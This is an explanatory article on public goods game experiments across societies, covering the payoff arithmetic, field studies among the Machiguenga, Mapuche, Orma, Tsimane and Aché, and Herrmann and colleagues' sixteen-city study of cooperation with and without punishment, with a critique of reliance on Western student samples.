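# Cooperation in Public Goods Games Across Societies, and the Problem of Western Samples

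## How the public goods game works and how societies are compared

A public goods game is an economic experiment about cooperation. Each member of a small group receives some money, called the endowment, and decides how much to put into a common fund, keeping the rest. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the members, including those who put nothing in. The game resembles paying taxes, maintaining an irrigation canal and other joint efforts that benefit people even if they don't contribute. A player who contributes little or nothing but still receives a share is called a free rider.

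Researchers have run public goods experiments since the 1970s, mostly with university students in North America and Western Europe. Psychologists call the populations these students come from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Such populations supply most research participants, but critics argue that they are a poor guide to people in general. Small-scale societies are populations of foragers, herders, horticulturalists or subsistence farmers who live mostly among people they know. Whether researchers find that the two kinds of population play differently depends on the rules of the game, which number they report, and how well the two experiments match.

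### The payoffs

Write *E* for the endowment, *c*ᵢ for the contribution of player *i*, and *m* for the return per token, which is what each member earns from one token in the fund. In a group of *n* players, player *i* then earns

*E* − *c*ᵢ + *m* × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ)

The return per token, which economists call the marginal per capita return, equals the multiplier divided by the group size. If the experimenter adds 60 percent to the fund and four people share it, the return is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4.

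A player who contributes a token gets back *m* tokens. If *m* is below 1, the player loses 1 − *m* on each token contributed, whatever the others do. For someone who cares only about their own earnings, keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice however the others behave. Each contributed token also pays *m* to every other member, so the group of *n* players receives *n* × *m* in total. If *m* is above 1/*n*, each contribution raises the group's total earnings, which are highest when everyone contributes everything. Individual and group interests therefore conflict when *m* is between 1/*n* and 1, or between 0.25 and 1 with four players.

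*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used groups of four players, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4. If each player keeps or gives all 20 tokens, the earnings in tokens are as follows.

| Situation | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four keep everything | – | 20 | 80 |
| One contributes, three keep | 8 | 28 | 92 |
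| Three contribute, one keeps | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| All four contribute | 32 | – | 128 |

In the third row, the fund holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each member. The free rider also kept 20 tokens and ends with 44, while the three contributors end with only 24 each. If the free rider had contributed too, all four would have earned 32. The free rider would have earned 12 tokens less, and the others 8 more each, or 24 more in total.

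Most real choices lie between the extremes, and the arithmetic there is the same. In an example from CORE Econ's *Repeated interaction*, a chapter of an open-access economics textbook, the three other players give 10 tokens each. A player who also gives 10 earns 26, while one who gives nothing earns 32, so each token given again reduces the player's earnings by 0.6.

### One round or ten, with the same people or new ones

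In a one-shot game, the players decide once and collect their money. In a repeated game, they make the same decision several times, typically ten. They receive a new endowment each round and learn about the group's contributions between rounds.

Repeating the game doesn't change the textbook prediction for selfish players, provided everyone knows which round is the last. In a ten-round game, a selfish player keeps everything in round ten because goodwill can no longer bring any benefit. If all the players foresee this, goodwill has no value in round nine either, and so on back to the first round. Ledyard (1993) points out in *Public Goods*, a survey of the experiments up to that time, that this reasoning is fragile, because a small probability that some players are not fully rational can be enough to make selfish ones contribute in the early rounds and stop towards the end. Players in a repeated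 game may therefore contribute in the first round partly to benefit in later rounds, a motive that is absent in a one-shot game.

One-shot field experiments are hard to compare with laboratory benchmarks from repeated games, because neither the first nor the last round of a repeated game is quite the same as a single decision. Henrich and Smith (2004), in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, describe this difficulty for a bargaining game, and it applies equally to public goods games. Players in the first round know that more rounds are coming and may adjust their strategy, while players in the last round have had nine rounds to learn. The first round is the closer match, since its players have not yet seen what anyone else does.

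Experimenters must also decide whether to keep the groups together. In a fixed-group design, called Partners, the same people meet in every round. In a reshuffled design, called Strangers, the computer forms new groups each round, which removes most of the reason to invest in goodwill. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, nevertheless found that Strangers contributed more. His players had 50 tokens each, in groups of five with a return of 0.5. Average contributions fell from 24.1 tokens to 5.8 among Partners and from 25.4 to 12.2 among Strangers. In a later experiment by Rachel Croson, with groups of four and the same return, Partners contributed more. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson 2008) compares the two results but does not settle which arrangement yields more. Comparisons between societies should use the same arrangement on both sides, because it is unclear which way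 a mismatch would push the result.

### What students do

When anthropologists began running the game abroad, the results from students seemed settled. Ledyard put typical contributions at 40 to 60 percent of the group optimum. Henrich and Smith took as their benchmark first-round averages of 40 to 60 percent of the endowment, even when players know that more rounds will follow. The average falls over repeated rounds but seldom reaches zero. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute this decline largely to players who want to contribute somewhat less than others do.

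In his conclusions, Ledyard widened the range to between 30 and 70 percent. These figures are averages: some individuals give nothing, some give everything and others give an amount in between. Average contributions also depend on the return per token. In the experiment that Mark Isaac, James Walker and Susan Thomas ran with Arizona undergraduates in 1984, contributions across all versions averaged 51 percent in round one and 37 percent in round ten. They fell from 43 to 17 percent when the return was 0.3, but only from 60 to 57 percent when it was 0.75.

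The Arizona figures include three measurements, and studies of cooperation across societies differ in which they report. The first-round level is the share of the endowment that players give before seeing anyone else's choice, so it most closely reflects the expectations and habits they bring to the game. The average over all rounds also reflects what happens in later rounds. The trend is the change in contributions from round to round, which a one-shot game cannot measure.

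Two groups can look similar on one of these measures and different on another. A group that gives 8 tokens in every round has nearly the same average as a group whose contributions fall in equal steps from 13 tokens to 4 over ten rounds (8 and 8.5), but the second group starts higher and ends lower. Andreoni's Partners and Strangers differ by about 3 percentage points of the endowment in round one, but over all ten rounds Partners give 33 percent and Strangers give 41. A researcher who compared only round one would report that the groups were similar, while one who compared only the ten-round averages would report that Strangers were more cooperative.

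Cross-cultural studies have the same ambiguity. Herrmann and colleagues reported average contributions over ten rounds for sixteen subject pools, the groups from which they recruited participants. These averages ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 tokens out of 20. CORE Econ's round-by-round chart of the same data shows contributions starting at about 8 to 14 tokens and ending at about 1 to 9. How much the populations differ therefore depends on whether we compare the first round, the last round, or the ten-round average. A low average in one city may reflect a low start, a steep fall, or both.

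### What a fair comparison requires

Ledyard counted at least twelve choices involved in designing even a very simple public goods experiment, including the size of the group, the endowment, the multiplier, whether players may talk, whether they sit face to face, whether others learn what they gave, and whether they play once or ten times. Each of the twelve had a significant effect on contributions in at least one experiment. Studies on two continents that differ on several of these points could therefore produce different average contributions even if their participants were alike. To avoid this problem, researchers need to run the same design in both places, which involves more than using the same payoff formula.

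Comparisons between societies first need stakes of similar local value. Ledyard reports that raising the stakes tends to lower contributions, though few experimenters had repeated the test. If the same sum is trivial in one place and a week's wages in another, its effect on contributions could therefore be mistaken for a cultural difference. Henrich and Smith matched the stakes to local earnings when they compared the Machiguenga, forest horticulturalists of the Peruvian Amazon, with students in Michigan and Los Angeles. In their version of the game, players take money out of a common pile instead of putting it in. The incentives are identical, since whatever a player leaves in the pile counts as a contribution. A Machiguenga player could take up to 5 soles and a student up to 20 dollars, and in both places a round paid about half a day's wage. The Machiguenga chose in whole soles, which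 gave them six options and no way to take exactly half, so the Michigan students had to choose in steps of 4 dollars to match.

Players who misunderstand the game can bias the results as well as add noise. Someone who doesn't know what the numbers mean will probably give about 50 percent, which falls within the student benchmark. Ledyard took this possibility seriously, and some of the evidence he gathered supports it. Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Hideki Yamaguchi gave some players a rough table of payoffs and others a detailed one. At a return of 0.7, players with the rough table began by giving about 40 percent, and those with the detailed table about 20. At a return of 1.4, where giving everything is best for the player as well as for the group, the figures were about 50 and 75 percent. Better information moved people towards their own interest in both cases, so generosity cannot explain all of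 the 40 percent given at the lower return. If one population understands the rules better than another, part of the difference in their contributions may come from comprehension, and the effect could go in either direction.

Field researchers therefore test their participants before play. Henrich and Smith worked through a long series of examples with each Machiguenga group and checked that players could follow the consequences. For the bargaining game they ran in the same population, a bilingual schoolteacher explained the rules again in Machiguenga from a translated script. They excluded several people who could not answer practice questions after more than half an hour of explanation. Such tests help keep confused players out of the data, but they may also bias the sample, because people who pass may differ from those who fail.

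When Henrich later ran the game with Mapuche farmers in southern Chile, he simplified it to two options, giving everything or giving nothing. Ledyard cites two experiments in which players contributed more when they could choose any amount than when they had only those two options, so an average from the simplified game cannot be compared directly with one from the usual game.

Anonymity matters when comparing societies because publicity seems to raise contributions more in some places than in others. Henrich and Smith describe an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which less anonymity made students from Hong Kong and especially mainland China behave very cooperatively but did not change how Canadian students behaved. The same populations may therefore rank differently depending on whether they play in public or in private. Researchers usually keep players' choices secret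 from one another. The Machiguenga and the American students, for example, wrote their choices on slips of paper and received their earnings in envelopes. The experimenter still saw the slips, however, and villagers may react differently to an experimenter who has lived among them than students do to one they meet for an hour.

The hardest condition to meet is that the participants be similar. Herrmann and colleagues met it by recruiting 1,120 undergraduates who were close in age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families, and were mostly strangers to one another. They played over computers in fixed, anonymous groups. This design rules out many other explanations for differences between cities, but students represent only a narrow part of any country's population, and researchers cannot recruit a matching sample in foraging societies, which have no universities.

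Players from the same village know each other and will meet again, which alone could change how much they contribute. In an experiment by John Orbell, Alphons van de Kragt and Robyn Dawes, 37.5 percent of players contributed when the benefit went to the people in their own room, and 19.6 percent when it went to a similar group next door, although the payoffs were the same and nobody had been allowed to talk. This suggests that familiarity should raise contributions in small-scale societies relative to those of students who are strangers, a point Henrich and Smith also make about their own samples. Acquaintance might therefore be the whole reason if villagers contribute more than students, but any lower contributions would come in spite of it.

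## Games played in small-scale societies

The first sign that people in small-scale societies might play economic games differently from students came from the ultimatum game, a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and a second player accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither receives anything. University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Yogyakarta had offered 40 to 50 percent on average. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who offered 26 percent on average, while graduate students in Los Angeles, playing for a similar number of days' pay, offered 48 percent. The Machiguenga also rejected only one of 21 offers.

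Nobody could yet tell whether Henrich had found a real difference or a quirk of one unusual experiment. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) describe the project that followed. In November 1997, with backing from the MacArthur Foundation, twelve fieldworkers and several behavioural economists met for three days in Los Angeles. They redesigned the usual laboratory games for remote places and for players who could not read. The fieldworkers took the games to 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn horticulturalists, four of nomadic herders and two of small farmers. Two years later they met again to compare results.

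Every fieldworker ran the ultimatum game, but only a few also ran a public goods game. The project therefore has public goods data from far fewer than fifteen societies, which matters because critics of WEIRD samples later drew on the project.

### Contributions in five societies

Five of the fifteen societies played a public goods game. Besides the Machiguenga and the Mapuche, they were the Tsimane, forager-horticulturalists of lowland Bolivia; the Aché of Paraguay, who lived entirely by foraging until about three decades before the study; and the Orma, herders in Kenya. The two comparison groups were the American students from Michigan and Los Angeles, and the non-Mapuche Chileans, whom the Mapuche call Huinca, who live in the small towns among the Mapuche farms.

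Henrich and colleagues compiled the results below. "Taking" marks the version in which players withdraw money from a common pot.

| Group | Players | Group size | Return per token | Framing | Mean contribution | Most common contribution (share of players) | Gave nothing / everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 21 | 4 | 0.375 | Taking | 22% | 0% (38%) | 38% / 0% |
| Mapuche students | 12 | 5 | 0.40 | Giving | 34% | 10% (42%) | 0% / 0% |
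| US students | 64 | 4 | 0.375 | Taking | 43% | 0% (33%) | 33% / 26% |
| Tsimane | 134 | 4 | 0.50 | Giving | 54% | 67% (17%) | 5% / 1.5% |
| Huinca students | 12 | 5 | 0.40 | Giving | 58% | 50% (25%) | 0% / 17% |
| Orma | 24 | 4 | 0.50 | Giving | 58% | 40% (37%) | 0% / 25% |
| Aché | 64 | 5 | 0.40 | Giving | 65% | 40% (30%) | 1.6% / 3.1% |

The figures in the Aché row are somewhat uncertain. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the project, has the same figures in its table, but its text puts the Aché mean between 40 and 60 percent and the peak at 50. The Aché clearly contributed a good deal, but they may not have been the most generous group.

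On average, the Tsimane and the Orma gave within the usual student range of 40 to 60 percent, the Machiguenga and the Mapuche students gave less, and the Aché gave near the top of the range or above it. Students were therefore not consistently more or less generous than villagers. The groups differed more in how individuals chose. A third of American students gave nothing and a quarter gave everything, while most Tsimane and Aché gave something in between. Complete free riding was common only among the Machiguenga and the Americans. In every other group, at most 5 percent of players gave nothing.

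How unusual a society looks also depends on which students it is compared with. The 2004 account by Henrich and colleagues adds two Swiss student samples from an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Students who met new partners every round gave 33 percent on average over the first five rounds, while students who stayed with the same partners gave 55 percent in the first round. The Mapuche students look ordinary compared with the first sample but uncooperative compared with the second. The 22-percentage-point gap between the two Swiss samples is about as large as the gap between the Machiguenga and the Americans.

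All these games were one-shot, so they are evidence only about the level at which people start.

### The Machiguenga and the American students

The comparison between the Machiguenga and the Americans is the most carefully matched in the project. Henrich and Smith seated four Machiguenga men or four women in a circle around a pile of 20 soles. The players averaged 20 years old, close to the age of undergraduates. The experimenters added 50 percent to whatever the players left in the pile and divided the total equally. The Machiguenga withdrew 77 percent of what they could, and the Americans 57 percent. A difference this large between the two distributions would arise by chance about one time in twenty if the two populations played alike (p = 0.05).

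The gap comes mainly from the 26 percent of Americans who left the full amount in the pot, which no Machiguenga did. Without them, the average American contribution would fall from 43 percent to about 23 percent, almost exactly the Machiguenga figure. Free riders explain little of the gap, since 38 percent of the Machiguenga and 33 percent of the Americans took the maximum.

Ledyard was concerned that student averages of around 50 percent might come from confused players who choose a middling amount. In the American sample, however, most students chose one of the two extremes, and the average was in the middle only because the extremes offset each other.

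After the private round, the experimenters held a public round without warning the players beforehand. Each player had to announce their withdrawal to the group and received their earnings in plain view. If fear of gossip or a wish for approval restrained people, withdrawals should have fallen. The 15 Machiguenga who played this round withdrew 80 percent, slightly more than in the private round. Henrich and Smith suggest that the Machiguenga had no shared rule about dividing money fairly within a group and little inclination to punish people who broke such rules.

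Publicity did not raise average cooperation among the Los Angeles students either, although they were strangers with little to fear from one another after the game. But about 44 percent changed how much they withdrew, all towards the middle. Those who took less had previously taken at least three quarters of the maximum, and those who took more had previously taken a quarter or less. Of the four students who took more, three had left everything in the pot the first time. They said that the others had taken advantage of them and that they now wanted to earn some money or punish the group. Such reactions could make contributions decline when a game continues, but four students are too few to establish this.

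In interviews, most Machiguenga said only that they had withdrawn the amount they wanted. Three men with more experience of outsiders described free riding, saying they had taken the maximum and hoped the others would take little. American students, by contrast, talked at length, and 38 percent of them used the words greed or selfishness. One who took the full 20 dollars said she felt "bad, greedy" but "got over it really quick". Henrich and Smith take such remarks as evidence that Americans share a belief that taking a lot reflects badly on a person. That seems right, although a third of the Americans took the maximum anyway. The brief Machiguenga answers are weaker evidence that the Machiguenga lacked this belief because, as Henrich and Smith note, the Machiguenga are not used to justifying their choices to an interviewer.

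### Mapuche, Huinca and a yes-or-no game

The second matched comparison took place at a small agricultural secondary school in Chol-Chol, a rural town in southern Chile. Henrich and Smith recruited 12 Mapuche and 12 Huinca students, all male and aged 17 to 22. They played in groups of five with an endowment of 1,000 pesos, about 40 percent of a day's pay. This time players gave money to a pot, and the experimenters doubled it because they had found doubling much easier to explain than a 50 percent increase.

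The Huinca gave 58 percent on average and the Mapuche 33 percent. More than 40 percent of the Mapuche gave just a tenth of their money, while no Huinca gave less than 30 percent. The two groups attended the same school, knew each other, and came from families of similar economic standing, so wealth and schooling don't easily explain the difference. But each group had only 12 people, so three students giving everything instead of nothing would account for the whole gap of 25 percentage points. The difference is not statistically significant at the conventional 0.05 level (p = 0.09).

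Henrich later played the all-or-nothing version with 28 adults from the Mapuche farming communities around Chol-Chol. Groups of four from the same community heard the game described as a contribution to a community project. Each player decided in secret, and exactly half gave their 1,000 pesos.

These farmers cooperated more than the Mapuche students, although Ledyard's survey suggests that an all-or-nothing choice tends to lower contributions. The return was higher (0.5 against 0.4), the game was described differently and the ages differed, so it is impossible to say which change mattered. Neither 33 nor 50 percent can be taken as the Mapuche level of cooperation.

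Henrich and Smith tested whether age, sex, wealth, income, household size, ancestry, community or command of the Mapuche language predicted which farmers would contribute. None did, though a sample of 28 people is too small to detect anything but a strong effect. The one reliable predictor was how many of the other players a farmer expected to contribute. Each additional expected contributor multiplied the odds of contributing by 11.7, which would raise a 10 percent chance to about 57 percent. The sample makes this estimate surely imprecise, but the relationship was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The farmers were also too optimistic, guessing on average that 70 percent would contribute.

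Similarly, in the American interviews, 88 percent of the students who withdrew more than half expected others to withdraw large amounts too. Economists call people conditional cooperators if they contribute more when others do, or when they expect others to. There seem to be such people among both Mapuche farmers and American students, even though the groups differ in many other ways. It is less certain that expectations cause contributions, because people who have decided to give may then assume that others will too.

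### Parallels with everyday life

The fieldworkers knew the societies well and looked for customs that resembled the way people played. The Machiguenga traditionally lived in scattered family units, and although most now live in villages, each family can still produce what it needs. Henrich and Smith often watched a village president blow a horn to call a meeting that nobody attended. Men largely avoided helping build a new schoolhouse, even when their leaders pleaded with them. The Machiguenga do cooperate when they dam a stream and poison the water to stun the fish, but each family then grabs as many fish as it can and nobody evens out the catch. On this reading, players who withdrew most of the pot were behaving normally and broke no rule.

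Mapuche farmers cooperate on some joint projects but not others. They generally agree that irrigation works and shared storage would be useful, but neither elected leaders nor government agents can get them to take part. Yet the same households supply labour, meat and wine for the *ngillatun*, a three-day harvest festival with hundreds of guests. People who contribute too little face gossip and, many believe, bad harvests and dead animals. A game run by an outsider who hands out cash is unlikely to remind players of the festival. If Henrich and Smith are right about this, the Mapuche students' low contributions reflect how they treat one kind of joint project, and a game that resembled the festival might have produced much higher ones.

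Orma communities hold a *harambee*, a collection from households to pay for something like a road or a school. According to Henrich and colleagues, Orma players saw at once that the public goods game resembled it and named the experiment "the harambee game". They gave 58 percent on average, and a quarter gave everything. Richer households are expected to give more in a real *harambee*, and richer Orma men also contributed more in the public goods game. Wealth did not predict their offers in the ultimatum game, which had not reminded them of the *harambee*.

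This is the project's best evidence that a particular custom shaped play, because the players compared the game to the custom and their contributions followed one of its rules. But the evidence is not very strong, because the researchers tested whether wealth predicted play in twelve data sets, counting both types of game, and found a significant link only in this one. If wealth had no effect anywhere and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would still be 46 percent. The researchers also proposed the custom as an explanation after seeing the result.

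### Does market integration explain the differences?

Besides individual customs, Henrich and colleagues attributed greater generosity to two general features of a society: more trade in markets and more dependence on cooperation outside the family to make a living. Frequent trade may teach people to expect strangers to cooperate, and people who hunt whales in large crews, as in Lamalera, Indonesia, may carry their habits of sharing into a game.

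The fieldworkers ranked their societies on these factors by standing in a line, comparing their society with those of the people next to them, and swapping places until nobody needed to move. They did this once for market integration, defined as how often people engage in market exchange, and once for payoffs to cooperation, defined as how far economic life depends on people outside the immediate family. They then averaged the market ranking with rankings of settlement size and political complexity, because the three were closely correlated. The researchers acknowledge that these rankings are subjective. They made them before the joint analysis, but each fieldworker had already run the games and presumably knew how their own society had played.

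The statistical analysis used average offers in the ultimatum game. It did not use public goods contributions. The estimated equation was

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × payoffs to cooperation + 0.012 × market integration

where offers are shares of the total sum. For the Orma, who scored 2 on payoffs and 9.25 on markets, the equation gives an offer of about 41 percent, and they actually offered 44. For the Machiguenga, who scored 1 and 4.5, it gives 34 percent against an actual 26. Together the two measures accounted for 47 percent of the variation in average offers between societies.

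No comparable analysis of the public goods results is possible with only five societies, but we can set their scores beside their play.

| Society | Payoffs to cooperation | Market integration | Mean ultimatum offer | Mean public goods contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimane | 1 | 2.75 | 37% | 54% |
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 26% | 22% |
| Mapuche | 2 | 4 | 34% | 34% |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 44% | 58% |
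| Aché | 6 | 5 | 48% | 65% |

The Orma and the Aché fit the theory, since each scores highest on one of the two measures and both contributed generously. The Tsimane do not fit it, because they have the lowest score on both measures yet gave more than twice as much as the Machiguenga.

To support extending the claim to public goods, Henrich and colleagues report that groups with high ultimatum offers also tended to make high public goods contributions, with a correlation of 0.79 across six groups (p = 0.06). The averages for the five societies above and the American students give the same correlation. This suggests that the two games have something in common, but it is indirect evidence that markets encourage contributions to a public good.

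Comparisons within societies also provide little support for the theory. Orma, Aché, Machiguenga and Tsimane who had worked for wages contributed no more to the public good than those who had not, and Tsimane living closer to the nearest market town contributed no more than those farther away. The most direct evidence one might hope for is therefore missing, but the theory could still be right, because a norm could spread through a whole society and influence people who rarely trade. The researchers also say they cannot tell whether trade makes people more cooperative or cooperative people find it easier to trade.

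### Objections to the comparisons

Twelve Mapuche students, 21 Machiguenga and 24 Orma are very small samples from which to generalise about a society. Henrich and colleagues say their samples were as large as those in typical laboratory studies, but they are referring to the ultimatum games, which averaged 38 pairs per society. Among the public goods games in the first table, only those with the Tsimane and the Aché had more than 24 players from a small-scale society. The yes-or-no game with Mapuche farmers had only 28 players. Half of them contributed, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent.

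The games varied in group size, return, stakes and framing. The Machiguenga had the lowest return, 0.375, while the Tsimane and Orma had 0.5. In the Arizona experiment described earlier, raising the return from 0.3 to 0.75 increased first-round contributions by 17 percentage points, so a difference of 0.125 might add roughly 5 points. The Tsimane gave 32 points more than the Machiguenga. The framing probably raised Machiguenga contributions, because they played the taking version, in which people tend to contribute more, according to Henrich and colleagues. Differences in the rules are therefore unlikely to explain why the Machiguenga gave the least, but they could easily change the order of groups with similar averages, such as the Tsimane, Orma and Aché.

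The researchers' main reply is that differences also appeared when the same experimenters ran the same game in two places. This is a good reply, but for public goods it applies to only two comparisons, Machiguenga with Americans and Mapuche with Huinca. The first comparison was not quite perfectly matched. For example, Henrich was absent from the Los Angeles sessions, and the students there could choose in steps of one dollar. Leaving out these students does not change the conclusion.

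The players in these games knew each other, which should raise contributions. Acquaintance therefore cannot explain why the Machiguenga gave so little, but it may partly explain why the Orma, Tsimane and Aché gave as much as American students or more. None of these three groups played a version with strangers, so we cannot conclude from these games that they would treat strangers as well as American students do.

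Many of the fieldworkers had lived in the communities for a long time, so they were also familiar to the people there. Henrich and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how long a fieldworker had spent in a community and the offers people made in the ultimatum game. They did not rule out that differences between experimenters affected some of the results.

**Comprehension.** Henrich tested players before the ultimatum game and also rated Mapuche players on their arithmetic and their grasp of the game's strategy. Neither rating predicted their offers. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation for the Machiguenga result. Confused players would probably spread their choices or settle on the middle, but the most common Machiguenga choice was the one that earned the individual the most money. Misunderstanding is harder to rule out for the Tsimane and Aché, whose contributions clustered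 away from both extremes, though years of schooling did not predict Tsimane contributions, which is some evidence against it.

In *Game Theory and Human Evolution* (2006), Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein criticized how researchers interpret such experiments. Even when an experimenter describes a game in neutral terms, they argued, players can interpret it through situations they know. If an Orma man treats the game as a *harambee* and a Machiguenga man treats it as a pile of money with no rules attached, they face the same payoffs but see themselves as playing different games. Their contributions then do not measure how much each man has of a single trait called cooperativeness.

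Experiments with students suggest that such interpretations matter. Henrich and Smith cite one by Madan Pillutla and Xiao-Ping Chen in which players gave 39 percent when the game was described as a contribution to a social event and 32 percent when it was described as an investment, although the payoffs were identical. That difference is small compared with the gap between the Machiguenga and the Orma, but a few words in an instruction sheet are also a much weaker influence than a lifelong custom.

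Henrich and colleagues largely accept the point. They consider two explanations for their results, that societies may instil general dispositions such as fairness, or that a game may remind players of a specific local rule. They think both probably happen, and they regard the Orma as a case of the second. A fair reply to the critics is that how people interpret a neutral game is itself a cultural difference. On that view, the experiments can show that people in different places respond differently to an unfamiliar offer of money from an outsider. They are much weaker evidence that one people is more cooperative than another in general.

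### Do the games predict cooperation outside them?

If the games measure a general willingness to help others, generous players should also be more helpful in daily life. In *Collective Action in Action*, Gurven and Winking (2008) tested this among the Tsimane by comparing people's offers in games with records of what the same people did in their villages. They used three games, none of them a public goods game: the ultimatum game; the dictator game, where the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives; and a version of the dictator game where a third person can pay to punish the giver.

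One of those activities was completing an unfinished well in the village of Cosincho, a public good because anyone could use the water. The research team bought the concrete, and the chief asked all 41 eligible men to help. Nineteen worked on at least one day, and together they supplied only 18 percent of the labor possible if every man had come every day. Men who worked more days did not make higher offers in either game. Among 18 men, the correlation between days worked and offers was −0.21 in the dictator game and 0.14 in the ultimatum game. Accounting for how far each man lived from the well did not change this result.

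In Fátima, another village, a visiting priest asked everyone to bring food for a feast. Members of 10 of the 85 households brought food or helped, and adults from 34 households came to eat. Helping was again unrelated to how people played (a correlation of 0.09 among 23 people). The researchers also recorded food sharing, visiting and the serving of home-brewed beer. People who gave away more of the food they produced made higher ultimatum offers, and people who often drank other people's beer gave slightly less in the dictator game. Neither result remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

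The samples were small, so these results cannot rule out a weak connection. Gurven and Winking calculated how many of their 20 tests should have been significant, before that correction, if behavior in the games and daily life were related. A strong relationship (a correlation of 0.6) should have produced 19, a moderate one (0.4) about 13, and a weak one (0.2) about 5. They found two, so a strong or moderate link across all these activities is unlikely.

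The daily activities were also mostly unrelated to one another. A man who dug the well was not especially likely to share food, for example, and of the fifteen possible pairs, only working on the well and serving beer were significantly correlated. Tsimane who gave more in the dictator game also gave more in the ultimatum game, so they seem to have been more consistent across games than in helping others in daily life. Gurven and Winking conclude that circumstances matter more than a stable helpful personality. Men who lived far from the well, for instance, had little reason to dig it.

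The closest evidence for public goods games comes from the Aché. Gurven and Winking report that Kim Hill and Michael Gurven compared Aché food sharing with contributions in public goods games and found no relationship, whether players contributed anonymously or in public. The Aché share meat widely and contributed generously as a group, so a game may reflect something about a society even when individual contributions don't show who is most generous. Gurven and Winking accept that several group-level results match local values, and give the Orma as an example.

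They also describe a case that gives reason for caution about finding such matches after the fact. In 1999 the Tsimane village of Cachuela made the lowest contributions of any village in a public goods game. This surprised the researchers, because people in Cachuela visited each other, worked together and shared food more than people elsewhere. Two years later the village split up after a series of conflicts ended in violence. The low contributions may have reflected a distrust that was hard to see in daily life, but the researchers thought of that explanation only after the split.

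## The same experiment in sixteen cities

In the field games, the rules differed from one society to the next, and most players knew each other. Economists can avoid both problems by running one design with students in several university laboratories. Early comparisons of this kind covered few countries. Jordi Brandts, Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Arthur Schram, for example, ran the same public goods experiment in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States, and reported in 2004 that behaviour differed little between them. But four rich countries are a narrow range for finding cultural differences. Herrmann and colleagues wanted the widest range they could get with comparable undergraduates, and their sixteen cities include Boston, Copenhagen, Samara, Riyadh and Chengdu.

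### The two games

Each student played twenty rounds with the same three partners. The first ten rounds were the ordinary game, with 20 tokens per round and a return per token of 0.4. In the second ten, players saw what each partner had contributed and could then assign each of them up to ten deduction points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the person punished three. Players made these decisions simultaneously, and nobody found out who had punished them.

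The backward reasoning that applies to contributions also implies that selfish players would never pay for deduction points, so the option to punish should not change how they play.

Punishment also costs the group. Each point destroys four tokens, while each token contributed raises the group's total earnings by only 0.6. The group therefore recovers the cost of a point only if that point leads its members to contribute at least 6.7 tokens more in later rounds. Even so, in experiments with similar rules in the United States and Western Europe, contributions had always risen once players could punish. Nobody had tested on a large scale whether the same would happen elsewhere.

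### Contributions with and without punishment

Students in the sixteen cities began the ordinary game by giving, on average, between about 40 and 71 percent of their 20 tokens, with a mean of 53 percent. Copenhagen started highest, at 14.1 tokens, while Minsk started at 12.8 and Dnipropetrovsk in Ukraine at 11.0, according to CORE Econ's *Collecting and analysing data from experiments Working in R*, a statistics exercise that uses the study's data. *The Seeds of Success* (Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi, 2023) gives 13.0 for Boston and 8.9 for Istanbul. Chengdu started at about 10. The lowest city started at just under 8, still well above the Machiguenga (22 percent) and the Mapuche students (34 percent), although those groups played only once.

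Contributions then fell in most cities during the ordinary game, but they held steady or rose in the game with punishment. The table shows each city's average contribution over all ten rounds of each game. The averages come from Herrmann and colleagues, and the sample sizes come from *Culture and cooperation* (Gächter, Herrmann and Thöni, 2010), a second analysis of the same data.

| City | Students | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
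|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 56 | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 68 | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| St Gallen | 96 | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Zurich | 92 | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Nottingham | 56 | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Seoul | 84 | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Bonn | 60 | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Melbourne | 40 | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 96 | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Minsk | 68 | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 152 | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
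| Dnipropetrovsk | 44 | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Muscat | 52 | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 64 | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 48 | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 44 | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

Average contributions differed significantly between cities in both games, but the gap between the highest and the lowest almost doubled, from 6.6 tokens to 12.3, when players could punish. Melbourne had the lowest average without punishment, below Riyadh and Istanbul, and one of the largest gains with it.

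We can check whether Western students stand apart by comparing average contributions in the seven Western European and English-speaking cities (Copenhagen, Bonn, Zurich, St Gallen, Boston, Nottingham and Melbourne) with those in the other nine. This calculation is not in the published articles, and it counts each city equally. Without punishment, the average is 8.7 tokens in the seven cities and 8.5 in the other nine. With punishment, the averages are 16.0 and 10.4. Weighting the cities by their number of students gives similar results, with averages of 9.1 and 8.6 without punishment and 16.2 and 11.1 with it. Knowing whether a city belongs to the Western group therefore barely helps predict how much its students contribute in the game without punishment.

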